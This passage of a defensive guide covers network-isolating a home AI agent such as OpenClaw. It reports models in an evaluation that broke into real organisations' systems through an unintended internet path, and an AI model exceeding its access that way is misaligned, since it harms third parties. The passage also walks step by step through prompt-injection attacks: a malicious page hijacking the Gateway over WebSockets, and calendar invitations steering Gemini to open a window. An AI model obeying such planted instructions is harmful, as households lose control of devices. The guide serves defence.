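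Moving the mini PC to its own network doesn't fully solve this. Rule 6 of the VLAN setup lets the laptop log in to the mini PC but gives the camera and television the same access. The owner can narrow the rule to SSH connections from 192.168.1.10 to 192.168.50.60 on port 22. A hijacked camera could still take over the laptop's address, so the mini PC also needs a login. A guest network usually keeps the household's devices out, but visitors who join it may be able to reach the agent.

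### Which connections a program accepts

A program that waits for connections chooses a listening address as well as a port. On the mini PC, the choice has these effects:

| Listening address | Who can connect |
|---|---|
| 127.0.0.1 or ::1 (loopback) | Programs on the mini PC, including its browsers |
| 192.168.50.60 | Also any device that can send packets to that address |
| 0.0.0.0 | Any device that can reach any of the mini PC's IPv4 addresses, including one on a VPN |
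| [::] | The same for IPv6, and on many systems for IPv4 too |

None of these settings alone exposes a home agent to the IPv4 internet, because the router drops unsolicited incoming packets. But if the owner forwards port 18789 on the public address 203.0.113.25 to the mini PC, the router sends 192.168.50.60 every connection to that port, including those from strangers. A program that listens on 0.0.0.0 receives these connections, but one that listens only on loopback doesn't, because the packets aren't addressed to 127.0.0.1.

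A reverse proxy accepts outside connections and passes them to another program, often on the same machine, so it can undo the protection of loopback. If the owner forwards a port to a reverse proxy on the mini PC, every stranger's connection appears to the agent program to come from 127.0.0.1.

Published counts of OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet include about 30,000 (the figure McKerchar cites), 42,000 and 135,000. These counts depend on how long the scan runs, whether it counts a machine with two addresses twice, and whether an installation that asks for a login counts as exposed. They also include rented servers and miss any agent that can be reached only through a hijacked television or a web page. A household learns more about its own exposure by checking its router for port forwards.

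### OpenClaw's listening address

OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, uses port 18789 for both its control page and the connections from its apps. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* describes the setting `gateway.bind`, which determines where the Gateway listens:

| Setting | Where the Gateway listens |
|---|---|
| `loopback` | Only on the machine itself |
| `lan` | On the local network |
| `tailnet` | On the machine's address in a Tailscale VPN, and on loopback |
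| `custom` | On an address the owner chooses |
| `auto` | On all interfaces (0.0.0.0) when OpenClaw runs in a container |

Accounts differ on whether early versions listened on all interfaces by default. Ordinary installations have listened only on loopback by default since at least February 2026. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) gave loopback as the default that month, and so does OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), an advisory about versions up to 2026.2.24.

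OpenClaw's default is different in containers. According to its *Bonjour discovery*, the Docker setup used `lan` by default in May 2026. In October, the default in a container was `auto`. The September edition of OpenClaw's network page gave loopback as the default without mentioning containers. Someone who installed OpenClaw in Docker would have found it listening on all interfaces, which may explain much of the disagreement. The default in the first versions, from January 2026, remains unclear.

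The owner can check which addresses the Gateway listens on by running `sudo ss -tlnp` on the mini PC and looking for port 18789. If the Gateway runs in a container, it usually has to accept connections from outside the container so that the host can reach it. The owner can then restrict access to the host by publishing the port as `127.0.0.1:18789:18789`. The shorter form, `18789:18789`, normally makes the port available to other devices too.

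### Passwords, tokens and pairing

Unless the owner has set up authentication, the Gateway refuses connections by default and won't start on a non-loopback address. The installer generates a token, a long random string that every client must present. The owner can choose a password instead, but people tend to choose passwords that a program can guess.

A token made with `openssl rand -hex 32` has 2^256 possible values, so guessing it is impractical no matter how fast an attacker tries. OpenClaw's `openclaw security audit` command warns about tokens and passwords shorter than 24 characters.

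A new device also has to pair with the Gateway, which the owner normally approves once. OpenClaw approves direct loopback connections automatically, but it treats connections from the local network or a Tailscale VPN as remote and requires the owner's approval.

Pairing doesn't protect the Gateway's web interface for other programs, where anyone with the token has full control. Even a small script that only needs to send the agent a reminder gets full control if the owner gives it the token. Using the token over an unencrypted connection from another device is also unwise, because someone who can intercept the traffic can copy the token.

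The owner can also give the agent commands through a chat app, so the list of people allowed to do this needs the same care. For several chat services, OpenClaw has a setting that recognises people by name, but on many services anyone can copy a display name. OpenClaw's developers included "dangerously" in the setting's title.

### Discovery broadcasts

OpenClaw can announce itself on the local network through mDNS, which Apple calls Bonjour, so that its phone apps can find it. The announcements start automatically on Macs and are off by default on Linux and Windows.

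| Detail | Minimal mode (default when announcements are on) | Full mode |
|---|---|---|
| That the machine runs an OpenClaw Gateway | Yes | Yes |
| Port number | Yes | Yes |
| Fingerprint of its encryption certificate, if it has one | Yes | Yes |
| Computer's name | Unclear | Yes |
| SSH port | No | Yes |
| Folder where OpenClaw is installed, which can include the owner's username | No | Yes |
| Name in a Tailscale VPN, if it has one | No | Yes |

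OpenClaw's two pages on the subject differ on whether the computer's name is exposed only in full mode. The discovery page restricts only the last three details in the table to full mode, while the network page lists the name among the details that full mode exposes.

In full mode, the announcements give a hijacked camera on the same network a username and an SSH port to try it on. Even in minimal mode, an attacker can find the Gateway without a scan. Turning the announcements off doesn't close any ports, so a scan will still find a Gateway that listens on the local network.

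Announcements can also mislead the owner's phone, because they carry no proof of who sent them. The camera could announce a fake Gateway under a familiar name. So OpenClaw's developers want the phone app to connect only over encryption and to ask the owner to confirm the certificate's fingerprint the first time it connects. The owner should compare that fingerprint with the one on the mini PC before accepting.

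### Why loopback isn't enough

Web pages can run scripts in the owner's browser. If the browser is on the same computer as the agent, a connection from a stranger's page to 127.0.0.1 starts inside the machine, so the firewall and the router don't stop it.

Browsers normally prevent a page from reading data from other sites. WebSockets, connections that stay open so both sides can send messages, are an exception. The browser attaches an Origin header naming the page's site, but the receiving program has to check it. OpenClaw's apps and its control page all use WebSockets.

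Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), published on 26 February, showed how a web page could use this to take over the agent. The flaw became known as ClawJacked. Luz, who leads research at the company, set out the details. Suppose the owner runs OpenClaw on the laptop with a password and opens a malicious page there:

1. A script on the page opens a WebSocket to 127.0.0.1, port 18789, and identifies itself as OpenClaw's command-line program.
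2. It guesses the password. In the laboratory, Luz reached more than 300 guesses a second from an ordinary browser script.
3. With the right password, it registers as a trusted device. The owner gets no prompt.
4. It sends the agent commands. It can also install skills and create scheduled tasks that keep running after the owner closes the page.

The three design errors that made this possible all came from assuming that a loopback connection, or one from a command-line program, comes from the owner.

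| Error | Why it may have seemed reasonable | Fix in version 2026.2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw checked the Origin header only for its control page and chat widget | Command-line programs and phone apps don't run in a browser | It checks the header for all direct browser connections |
| Wrong passwords from loopback didn't count towards the limit | A limit could lock out the owner's own programs | The limit applies to browser connections, even from loopback |
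| New devices on loopback paired automatically | The owner would be using the same computer | Browser connections no longer pair silently, except from OpenClaw's own control page |

The most serious flaw was the missing limit on password guesses. A script making 300 guesses a second can try 100,000 common passwords in less than six minutes. At OpenClaw's normal limit of ten attempts a minute, that would have taken about a week, and the owner would have had to leave the page open the whole time for the script to finish.

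According to the advisory on OSV, the attack worked only if the owner used a password instead of a token, had chosen one that a program could guess, and opened the malicious page. This is a more careful description than Oasis Security's, which was that any website could take full control of the agent. The severity score in the advisory is 7.5 out of 10 under one version of the standard scoring system and 5.7 under a newer one. Oasis Security sells software for controlling what agents can access, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but it did demonstrate the whole attack.

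OpenClaw released the fix within a day of the report. The current version limits wrong password guesses from browsers separately for each website, so an attacker with several domains may get several sets of guesses. For other loopback connections, it slows repeated failures but never locks anyone out, and its developers concede that this doesn't stop an attacker who opens many connections at once. A random token is too hard to guess for either weakness to matter.

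Similar flaws have appeared elsewhere in OpenClaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-28458* (2026) describes a second port, 18792, that OpenClaw used to control a browser without requiring authentication. An attacker who connected to it could steal login cookies and run scripts in other tabs. OSV's *CVE-2026-32302* (2026) describes how untrusted web pages could get administrator access when OpenClaw relied on a reverse proxy to handle logins. Version 2026.3.11 fixed this flaw, so an owner who stopped updating after the ClawJacked fix would still have had it.

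### What browsers now block

Browser makers have since closed much of this gap by requiring permission for local network access. *Local network access*, from the developer reference site MDN, explains that a page from the public internet needs the owner's permission to contact a local or loopback address, and a page from a device on the local network needs it to contact loopback. One permission covers local devices, and another covers programs on the same computer.

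| Browser | Ordinary requests to local addresses | WebSockets to local addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Prompt since version 142 (October 2025) | Prompt since version 147 (April 2026) |
| Edge | Prompt since version 143 | Generally follows Chrome |
| Firefox on desktop | Prompt for everyone since version 153 | Prompt since version 154 |
| Safari, as of February 2026 | No prompt | Blocks unencrypted WebSockets from encrypted pages |

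ClawJacked used WebSockets. In February 2026, Chrome asked for permission before a page made an ordinary request to a local address, but not before it opened a WebSocket to one. Google's *Chrome 147* (2026) announced the extension of this prompt to WebSockets. For Firefox, CyberInsider reported that version 153 turned on the protection by default for desktop users, and Mozilla's *[LNA] Enable LNA Restrictions for Websockets* records that version 154 extended it to WebSockets.

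In Chrome, the prompt is for permission to "Access other apps and services on this device" or "Access other devices on your local network", according to the printing-software maker QZ. The owner should refuse unless they were just trying to connect that site to something at home. A site that triggers the prompt isn't necessarily malicious. A Chrome engineer noted in the discussion of Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) that some sites open local WebSockets to detect fraud.

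The permission has several gaps:

- It applies to the site, not to one program. If the owner lets a shipping site reach its label-printing software, a script on that site can also try port 18789.
- Chrome doesn't restrict a page that sends the whole tab to a local address. The page can't read the result, but a badly designed device may act on the request.
- A page from one local device can contact another without a prompt. If the owner opens the hijacked camera's settings page on the laptop, a script there can try the mini PC, as long as the router lets the laptop connect to it.
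- Apps on Android that show web pages through the system's built-in web view don't have the WebSocket restriction.

The agent's own browser needs particular attention because it opens strangers' pages on the same machine as the Gateway, often with nobody watching. It should be up to date and have no saved permissions for local access. In Firefox, the owner can review these permissions under Settings > Privacy & Security > Permissions, where they appear as "Device apps and services" and "Local network devices" (Mozilla, *Control personal device and local network permissions in Firefox*).

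### Close the interface

For OpenClaw on the mini PC, the owner can close most of these routes in one sitting:

1. Update OpenClaw and every browser on the mini PC and the laptop.
2. Put the following settings in `~/.openclaw/openclaw.json`, with a new random token, and restart the Gateway:

```
{
  gateway: {
    bind: "loopback",
    auth: { mode: "token", token: "your-token" }
  },
  discovery: { mdns: { mode: "off" } }
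}
```

3. Run `openclaw security audit` and turn off any setting it reports as dangerous. The list `allowedOrigins` should not contain `"*"`, which accepts control-page connections from every website.
4. Delete any port forward to the mini PC on the router. The router may list ports that programs opened through UPnP on a separate page.
5. Make sure the router's IPv6 firewall blocks incoming connections to the mini PC.
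6. Narrow rule 6 to the laptop and port 22, for both IPv4 and IPv6.
7. Run `sudo ss -tlnp` again. Port 18789 should appear only with 127.0.0.1 or [::1].

An agent with a shell may be able to edit the settings file and reopen the port, so steps 4 to 6 are still necessary when the listening address is correct.

### Remote access through SSH or a VPN

With the Gateway on loopback, the laptop can't open the control page directly. An SSH tunnel carries the connection instead. The owner runs this command on the laptop, with their own account name on the mini PC in place of `owner`:

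```
ssh -N -L 127.0.0.1:18789:127.0.0.1:18789 owner@192.168.50.60
```

The owner then opens `http://127.0.0.1:18789` in the laptop's browser. SSH encrypts the traffic and sends it to port 22 on the mini PC, where the SSH service passes it to the Gateway. The mini PC should accept SSH logins only with a key, because the camera could try to guess a password. The owner should leave out the `-A` option, which lets programs on the mini PC use the laptop's SSH keys.

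While a tunnel is open, port 18789 is available on the laptop's loopback address, so pages in the laptop's browser can try to connect to it. These connections appear to the Gateway to come from its own machine. The token and the browser's prompt protect against these attempts, and closing the tunnel after use removes the route.

The control page also needs caution because OpenClaw can display small pages that the agent has written, and OpenClaw's developers advise treating these as untrusted. The tunnel makes these pages appear to come from the laptop, so the browser may let them contact other local programs without asking for permission. Using a separate browser profile keeps them away from the owner's saved logins but doesn't stop them from contacting those programs.

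A private VPN is safer than a port forward for access from outside the house because only the owner's devices can join it. OpenClaw's developers recommend Tailscale Serve, which keeps the Gateway on loopback and forwards connections to it from the VPN. Tailscale Funnel has a similar name but publishes the service to the public internet.

When OpenClaw manages Tailscale Serve itself, its control page by default accepts a person's Tailscale identity in place of the token. OpenClaw advises turning this off by setting `gateway.auth.allowTailscale` to `false` if untrusted code may run on the same machine, which is the case for any agent that installs skills or runs downloaded programs.

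As with a rented server, the VPN's rules must block connections that the agent's machine starts. If the household already limits the mini PC to a proxy, Tailscale may not work there without another exception. Running the VPN on the router avoids this exception. The owner's phone connects to the router, which lets the phone reach only port 22 on the mini PC, and an SSH app on the phone opens the tunnel.

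### Tool servers and model servers

An agent often depends on other programs that listen for connections. MCP connectors may run as part of the agent program, with no port of their own, or as separate servers. A household that runs its language model at home has a model server as well. Suppose the check on the mini PC shows these entries:

| Address and port | Program | What the owner should do |
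|---|---|---|
| 127.0.0.1:18789 | OpenClaw Gateway | Keep it, with a token |
| 0.0.0.0:22 | SSH service | Allow only the laptop, with a key |
| 0.0.0.0:11434 | Ollama, which runs language models | Change it to 127.0.0.1 |
| [::]:8000 | MCP connector for email | Change it to 127.0.0.1 and require a token |

Ollama listens on loopback by default, but many guides suggest changing the address to 0.0.0.0 so that other computers can use the model. Ollama doesn't require a password, so any device that can reach the port can use the mini PC's processor and delete the downloaded models. The email connector is more dangerous because someone who connects to it can read the owner's mail without manipulating the agent.

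Moving these servers to loopback keeps other devices out, but web pages can still reach them, as happened with OpenClaw. A connector should therefore require a token, check the Origin header and reject requests addressed to a host name it doesn't recognise, which stops a web page from reaching it through DNS rebinding. If the connector's documentation mentions none of these protections, the owner is better off with one that runs inside the agent program and opens no port.

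## Allow the agent to use chosen home devices

Once isolated, the agent can no longer turn on a light, read a scanned letter or print a boarding pass. The owner can restore these functions one at a time, limiting each to one device, one port and a login with few permissions. In the example home, only the lights need a firewall exception, because files and print jobs can travel over the SSH connection that the laptop already uses.

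### Lights through the smart-home hub

The inventory found a token on the mini PC that can operate the hub's locks as well as its lights. The owner should revoke it first, then add a rule above rule 4, which would otherwise block the connection:

| Rule | From | To | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 192.168.50.60 | 192.168.1.50, TCP port 8123 | Allow |

Port 8123 is the usual port for Home Assistant, a popular free smart-home program that the example hub runs. On OpenWrt, the rule looks like this:

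```
config rule
    option name 'agent-to-hub'
    option src 'agent'
    option src_ip '192.168.50.60'
    option dest 'lan'
    option dest_ip '192.168.1.50'
    option dest_port '8123'
    option proto 'tcp'
    option family 'ipv4'
    option target 'ACCEPT'
```

The owner should also reserve 192.168.1.50 for the hub in the router's settings. Otherwise the router may later give that address to another device, and the exception would apply to that device. If the agent uses the Squid proxy, its program has to contact the hub directly, because Squid blocks requests to private addresses.

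Most guest networks don't allow exceptions like this one. If the household's devices are behind an inner router, the owner can forward port 8123 on that router to the hub, and the agent connects to 192.168.50.2.

Rule 3a opens the port, but the hub's settings and locks are behind the same port, so the login matters more than the rule. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes several addresses through which an agent can connect:

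| Address on the hub | What the agent can use | Account it needs |
|---|---|---|
| `/api/mcp`, default settings | Every tool, including one that can perform any action | Administrator |
| `/api/mcp`, device control only, read-only | The state of chosen devices | Ordinary user, if the owner turns off the administrator requirement |
| `/api/mcp/assist` | Reading and controlling chosen devices | Ordinary user |

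The chosen devices are those the owner has exposed to voice assistants. For the example home, `/api/mcp/assist` is the right address, with the lights exposed but not the locks, alarm or garage door. Scenes and scripts need checking too, because a harmless-sounding "Arriving home" scene may also unlock the door.

This address limits the tools that the agent's program receives, but it may not limit what the login can control. Home Assistant's *Can I Have User Permissions?* (2019) explained that ordinary users can control every device and read-only users can control none. A parent in the forum thread *Give users a single dashboard… nothing else…* wanted each child to control only their own room and learned that Home Assistant had no such feature. The underlying permission system can grant access to a single kitchen light, as Home Assistant's developer documentation shows, but editing the permissions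 file by hand is unreliable.

A hijacked agent with a shell might therefore take its token and send an unlock command to the hub's general interface. The owner can check what the token reaches by running this on the mini PC, with the real token in place of `TOKEN`:

```
curl -H "Authorization: Bearer TOKEN" http://192.168.1.50:8123/api/states
```

If the lock appears in the reply, the owner should assume that the agent can operate it. The simplest remedy is to remove the lock and the alarm from this hub and control them from their manufacturer's app. A more technical owner can set up a reverse proxy that holds the token and passes on only requests for `/api/mcp/assist`. Rule 3a must then point to the proxy instead of port 8123.

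Some guides recommend much wider access. ModemGuides' *Run Your Own AI Agent on Your Home Network* sensibly recommends a firewall rule that lets the agent reach the internet and Home Assistant but not computers or storage drives. It then has readers install a community connector called ha-mcp and suggests locking and unlocking a door as a test. The guide tells readers to confirm that the agent sees only exposed devices, but that limit is a feature of Home Assistant's built-in connector, not ha-mcp. Glama, a directory of such connectors, lists tools in ha-mcp that can restart the hub and, in a test version, change its configuration files.

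Claude's desktop app connects to Home Assistant from Anthropic's data centre, so the hub has to be reachable from the internet, and rule 3a has no effect on that connection. If the agent program connects from the mini PC instead, the hub doesn't have to be reachable from the internet.

### Files from the storage drive

For a batch of scanned letters, copying is safer than sharing. The owner puts the letters in a folder on the laptop and runs this command there:

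```
scp -r ~/for-agent owner@192.168.50.60:inbox/
```

The narrowed rule 6 already allows this connection, so the firewall needs no new exception. The agent never gets a login for the storage drive, and if it deletes its copy of a letter, the original is still on the drive. The laptop can fetch the results in the same way.

Copying becomes tedious if the folder changes every hour. In that case, the owner can share the folder directly:

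1. On the storage drive, create an account for the agent that can read one folder and open nothing else. Turn off guest access.
2. Add a rule above rule 4 that allows 192.168.50.60 to reach 192.168.1.20 on TCP port 445.
3. From the mini PC, log in with the new account. Try to delete a test file and to open another folder. Both attempts should fail.

The read-only setting has to be on the drive, because an agent with administrator rights on the mini PC can get around one set there. An owner can also connect the folder to the mini PC as read-only, but the agent can reconnect it without that restriction. Only the drive's permissions would then stop it from changing the files.

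The firewall can't limit the agent to one shared folder, because all the folders use port 445. A flaw in the drive's file-sharing service could therefore expose the backups too, so the drive needs current software. If the agent has to save files there, it should have a separate, empty folder with a size limit. Read-only access doesn't keep the letters private, because the agent can still send their contents to any service on its allowlist.

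### Printing through a queue

An exception for port 631 on the printer would let the agent print, but many printers also offer their settings page on that port. In the example home, this page has no password.

A folder can serve as the queue instead. The agent saves each document as a PDF in a folder called `outbox` on the mini PC, the laptop fetches it with `scp`, and the owner looks at it before printing. This takes a minute and needs no new rule.

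Someone who wants the agent to print unattended can run a print queue on a small computer on the household's network, using printing software such as CUPS, which comes with most Linux systems. The firewall lets the agent's mini PC reach port 631 on that computer, and CUPS passes the jobs to the printer. The owner can pause the queue to check jobs before they print. CUPS also serves its administration pages on port 631, so it should accept administrative changes only from the computer it runs on.

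### Why the agent can't find the devices

After the owner adds rule 3a, the agent may still be unable to connect to `homeassistant.local`. Names that end in `.local` depend on mDNS, which sends queries to a group address, 224.0.0.251. Routers don't normally forward messages for that address between networks, so the query never reaches the hub. Entering 192.168.1.50 instead of the name solves the problem.

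Many routers also offer a relay, sometimes called an mDNS repeater or reflector, that copies these messages between networks. Rule 4 still blocks the connections themselves, but the relay gives a hijacked agent the names, addresses and services of the household's devices.

A relay usually works in both directions, so the mini PC could announce a fake printer under a familiar name, and someone in the household might send it a document. None of the three paths above needs a relay. If another task does, the owner should limit the relay to one type of service and, if the router allows it, one direction.

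### What a firewall can't judge

Once rule 3a is in place, the router allows the agent's request to turn on the hall light whether the owner or a malicious web page prompted it, because the agent sends the same packets in both cases.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed what this can mean with real devices in an apartment. They used prompt injection to take over Google's Gemini assistant:

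1. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The user asks Gemini about upcoming events, and Gemini reads the title.
3. The instructions tell Gemini to wait until the user types a word such as "thanks".
4. The user thanks Gemini, which then opens a window through Google Home.

Similar invitations turned on a boiler and the lights. The delay in step 3 got around one of Google's protections. The part of Gemini that read the calendar couldn't start the part that controlled the home, but it passed its output to a central model that could. A home firewall wouldn't have helped, because Gemini had permission to use Google Home.

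The researchers assessed 14 possible outcomes, including theft of emails and video spying, and rated ten as high risk or worse. They rated the window attack critical because someone could take pictures of the user at home through the open window. They gave the next-highest impact score, severe, to the risk that a burglar could climb in. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, and the paper gives no success rates. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, although some calendar settings block invitations from unknown senders.

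Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded by requiring users to confirm sensitive actions, including device control, and by improving its filters for suspicious links and hidden instructions. Google also reran the original prompts and variations of them and said the defences worked, but its statement contains no figures.

The competition Dziemian and colleagues ran later that year also included home automation, with simulated tools. They don't report a separate success rate for it. The wider group of scenarios, which combined home automation with shopping, health care and finance, had a rate of 4.8%, compared with 2.5% for coding. One attack threatened to terminate the model unless it opened a garage door before doing anything else. Another faked a user message approving the action.

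The second trick could fool an agent that looks for approval in its own conversation. The confirmation should therefore come through a channel the agent can't write to, such as a prompt the hub sends to the owner's phone.

An agent with a microphone or camera may also mistake a television for its owner. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 17 short videos of acted scenes, 14 of which called for no action. Each AI set-up wrongly acted in zero to four of those 14. The set-ups were also far too cautious in the three scenes that did call for action. All but one refused or asked the user every time, and none raised the alarm for a real fall. The sample is tiny, but a household shouldn't replace a dedicated fall alarm with an agent on this evidence.

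Agents also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested six models on 250 requests. Each request involved several devices, and some requests included parts that couldn't be carried out. The score fell when a model left out a correct command or added a wrong one. The best combination of model and method scored 89.9%, and the worst scored 27.7%. On 25 harder cases, such as power cuts and sensors that disagree, no combination scored above 49%. Newer models may do better.

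In their own Home Assistant trial, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave the agent a temporary token that a person could revoke at any time, and they connected no critical devices. A household can likewise give the agent only devices whose worst misuse it can tolerate. It might accept the nuisance of a lamp coming on at night, for example, but not the cost of a boiler running for a week. The hub can also enforce limits that the router can't, such as turning the boiler off after an hour no matter who turned it on.

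### Letting an agent manage the router

The router is a different case because an agent that can log in to it can remove the isolation rules.

An agent can also be useful there. In an autumn 2026 experiment, the writer Iván Linares had two agents examine his home router, according to the Italian website Melablog. One, based on Hermes, ran locally and sorted the connected devices into levels of trust. The other, OpenAI's Codex, worked in a browser tab open on the router's settings page.

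Both agents flagged the same unfamiliar devices. Linares unplugged things one at a time and identified two of them as a security camera and a forgotten sensor. The more important discovery was that WPS, which lets a device join the Wi-Fi with a button or a PIN, was still on. WPS is a known weak point, and Linares thought he had turned it off long ago. Codex proposed several changes and explained them. After he approved them, it applied them and restarted the router. Everything still worked afterwards, though he couldn't tell whether the Wi-Fi was faster.

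This is a second-hand account of one router, but it suggests that most of the security benefit came from reading the settings, which an agent can do without a login. The owner can copy the device list and settings into a conversation, leaving out passwords, and make any suggested changes by hand. This takes longer, and the owner may make a mistake entering them, but the agent can't change a rule without the owner's knowledge.

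Even the device list can carry a prompt injection, because each device supplies its own name. A visitor's phone or a hijacked camera could have a name that contains an instruction. Codex had the settings page open, so it could have acted on that instruction immediately.

Temporary access makes sense for a single job that the owner can describe beforehand and check afterwards, such as creating VLAN 50 on a router with confusing menus. It is a poor choice for routine maintenance, since nobody will watch every session. For a single job, the owner can proceed as follows:

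1. Save a backup of the router's settings where the agent can't reach it.
2. Start a new agent session on the laptop, without skills, email or access to other websites. The agent on the mini PC has read too much text from strangers to be a good choice.
3. Log in to the router personally, in a separate browser profile, so that the agent never receives the password.
4. Have the agent explain each change, and read the page before allowing it to save.
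5. Log out, close the session and go through the firewall rules, port forwards, DNS servers and remote-access settings, comparing them with a record from before the session.
6. Change the router's password if the agent could have seen it.

The same caution applies to a large job on the storage drive, such as renaming ten years of photos. The owner can back up the photos to a disk, unplug the disk, give the agent's account write access to only the photo folder, and remove that access when the job is done.

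## Test the isolation and respond to a suspected compromise

Each exception in the router's rules can open more than the owner intended, and a rule that has no effect looks the same on the settings page as one that works. The owner can only tell them apart by trying the connections. GitLab's three goals for isolating a work laptop also suit an agent: no direct connections to or from other home devices, no access to the router's settings page, and working internet access.

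The tests below assume that the example home has the VLAN, the proxy and the exception for the lights.

### Start with a target that answers

A failed connection is evidence of a block only if the same connection works from somewhere else. LinuxLinks' *NETGEAR Orbi 770* used this comparison to test whether the router's extra Wi-Fi networks are separate. The reviewer started a small web server on a cabled computer, confirmed that a device on the main Wi-Fi could open it, and then tried to open it from the other two networks.

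| From | Address range | Web server | Storage drive | Router's settings page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest network | 192.168.2.0/24 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Network for smart devices | 192.168.1.0/24, as on the main network | Opened | Listed its shared folders | Opened |

Netgear advertises the Orbi's WiFi networks as "Separate WiFi Networks for secure access", but an agent on the one for smart devices would still be on the main network, just with a different WiFi name. LinuxLinks tested only IPv4 and one firmware version, so an Orbi owner still has to run the IPv6 tests.

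The example home's laptop normally offers no services to other devices, so it needs a test server too. The owner runs `python3 -m http.server 8000 --bind ::` in a folder that holds only a test file. This server normally answers over both IPv4 and IPv6. With the phone on the main Wi-Fi, the owner then tries to open the test file at the laptop's IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, the storage drive's shared folders, and the router's settings page. All of them should open.

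### Run the tests

The owner should type the commands personally, in the place where the agent's tools run, which is inside the virtual machine if the agent runs in one. The address ending in `::20` belongs to the storage drive, the one ending in `::10` belongs to the laptop, and `fe80::1` is a placeholder for the router's own fe80 address.

```
nmap -Pn --reason -p 80,443 192.168.50.1 192.168.1.1 203.0.113.25
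nmap -6 -Pn --reason -p 80,443 fe80::1%eth0
nmap -6 -Pn --reason -p 80,443 2001:db8:1234:5650::1
nmap -Pn --reason -p 445 192.168.1.20
nmap -6 -Pn --reason -p 445 2001:db8:1234:5601::20
nmap -Pn --reason -p 8000 192.168.1.10
nmap -6 -Pn --reason -p 8000 2001:db8:1234:5601::10
nmap -Pn -p 445 storage.local
curl --noproxy '*' --connect-timeout 5 https://drop.example
curl -x http://192.168.50.1:3128 https://drop.example
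curl -x http://192.168.50.1:3128 https://packages.example
```

The owner repeats the `storage.local` test with the names of the router and the laptop, then tries to connect to the mini PC from the laptop and the phone. A port-scanning app is enough for the phone test.

| From | To | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini PC | Router's settings page, three IPv4 addresses | Blocked | Blocked |
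| Mini PC | Router's settings page, fe80 address | Blocked | Blocked |
| Mini PC | Router's settings page, 2001:db8:1234:5650::1 | Blocked | **Port 443 open** |
| Mini PC | Storage drive, IPv4 and IPv6, port 445 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Mini PC | Laptop, IPv4 and IPv6, port 8000 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Mini PC | Router, storage drive and laptop, by name | Name not found | Name not found |
| Mini PC | Hub, 192.168.1.50, port 8123 | Open | Open |
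| Mini PC | Hub, all other ports | Blocked | Blocked |
| Mini PC | drop.example, without the proxy | No connection | No connection |
| Mini PC | drop.example, through the proxy | Proxy refuses | Proxy refuses |
| Mini PC | packages.example, through the proxy | Loads | Loads |
| Laptop | Mini PC, port 22 | Open | Open |
| Laptop | Mini PC, port 18789, IPv4 and IPv6 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Phone | Mini PC, port 22 | Blocked | Blocked |

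The owner also has to test from outside the home by connecting the laptop to the phone's hotspot, with the phone's own Wi-Fi off, and scanning the home's public address, as OpenClaw recommends for exposed servers. In the example home, no port should be open. The storage drive's public IPv6 address needs the same check, because Rye and colleagues' scan of home networks found more than 21,000 cases where Windows-style file sharing was reachable at an internal IPv6 address but not at the external one. If the mobile provider doesn't offer IPv6, the owner needs a different outside connection for the IPv6 check.

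### Diagnose the failed test

The settings page opened at only one of the router's addresses, which suggests that rule 3 works but its address list is incomplete. The owner had entered the router's IPv4 addresses and its fe80 address but forgotten its public IPv6 address. The rule that blocks the household's IPv6 range didn't block the page because, on this router, it applies only to packets being forwarded to other devices.

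Adding the missing address would fix the problem only until the internet provider changed that address. ddbnj described the same failure in *Firewall rule blocking access to pfsense gui not working*, about pfSense, a free firewall system. A guest could open the settings page over public IPv6 although the rules blocked the private ranges, and ddbnj worried that a rule for the current address would stop working without anyone noticing. The reply in the thread suggested pfSense's "This Firewall" setting, which stands for all of the router's addresses. On OpenWrt, the `input` line for the agent's zone also covers all of them.

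Other failures usually have a different cause:

- If every home device answers and the mini PC's address begins with 192.168.1, it is still on the main network.
- If the mini PC has an address on VLAN 50 but home devices answer, the router is probably forwarding traffic between VLANs. The owner who wrote *Segregating VLAN Groups?* discovered this on Firewalla equipment after pinging devices in groups that were supposed to be separate.
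- If the settings page opens over IPv4, the router may have a rule the owner never wrote. According to Netgate's *Rule Methodology*, pfSense automatically lets any device on its main internal network reach the settings page, so that nobody gets locked out. This matters if the owner moved the household to a new network and left the agent on the original one.
- If even the permitted website doesn't load, the proxy's log will show whether the request arrived.

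After any correction, the owner should run the whole set again, since a new rule can override an old one.

### Results that give false reassurance

A failed ping is weak evidence that a device is isolated. Nmap's *Host Discovery* notes that many devices and firewalls block ping, so a storage drive that doesn't reply may still share files. The `-Pn` option makes Nmap check the ports even if the device seems absent.

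Nmap's "closed" also needs care. On the flat network, a refusal came from the device itself, but with a router in between, the router can send it. From the Orbi's guest network, all five ports that LinuxLinks scanned appeared closed, including port 8000, where the web server was running. The owner can interpret the results as follows:

| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| Open | The mini PC reached the service |
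| Closed, on a port that answered the phone | The router refused the connection |
| Closed, on a port that nobody had checked | Perhaps only that no service was running |
| Filtered, or no answer in time | A firewall dropped the packet, or the device was asleep |
| Network unreachable, over IPv6 | The mini PC has no IPv6 route, so the packet never left |
| Name not found | The lookup failed, which is no evidence about the address |

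A sleeping laptop is easy to mistake for a protected one, so the owner should open the test file from the phone again after the last test. A "Network unreachable" error can also be mistaken for a firewall block. *How I got Matter over Thread working on a segmented UniFi network* (2026) explains that this error comes from the computer's own operating system, whereas a firewall block appears as a timeout or a reset. A test that returns this error hasn't checked the firewall's IPv6 rules, and an update that turns IPv6 on could later expose the storage drive.

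Asking the agent whether it is isolated proves nothing, because the model may just repeat its instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt told the models that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left a connection open, and the models broke into three organisations' real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor its testing partner noticed until July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic concluded that checking every internet path beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

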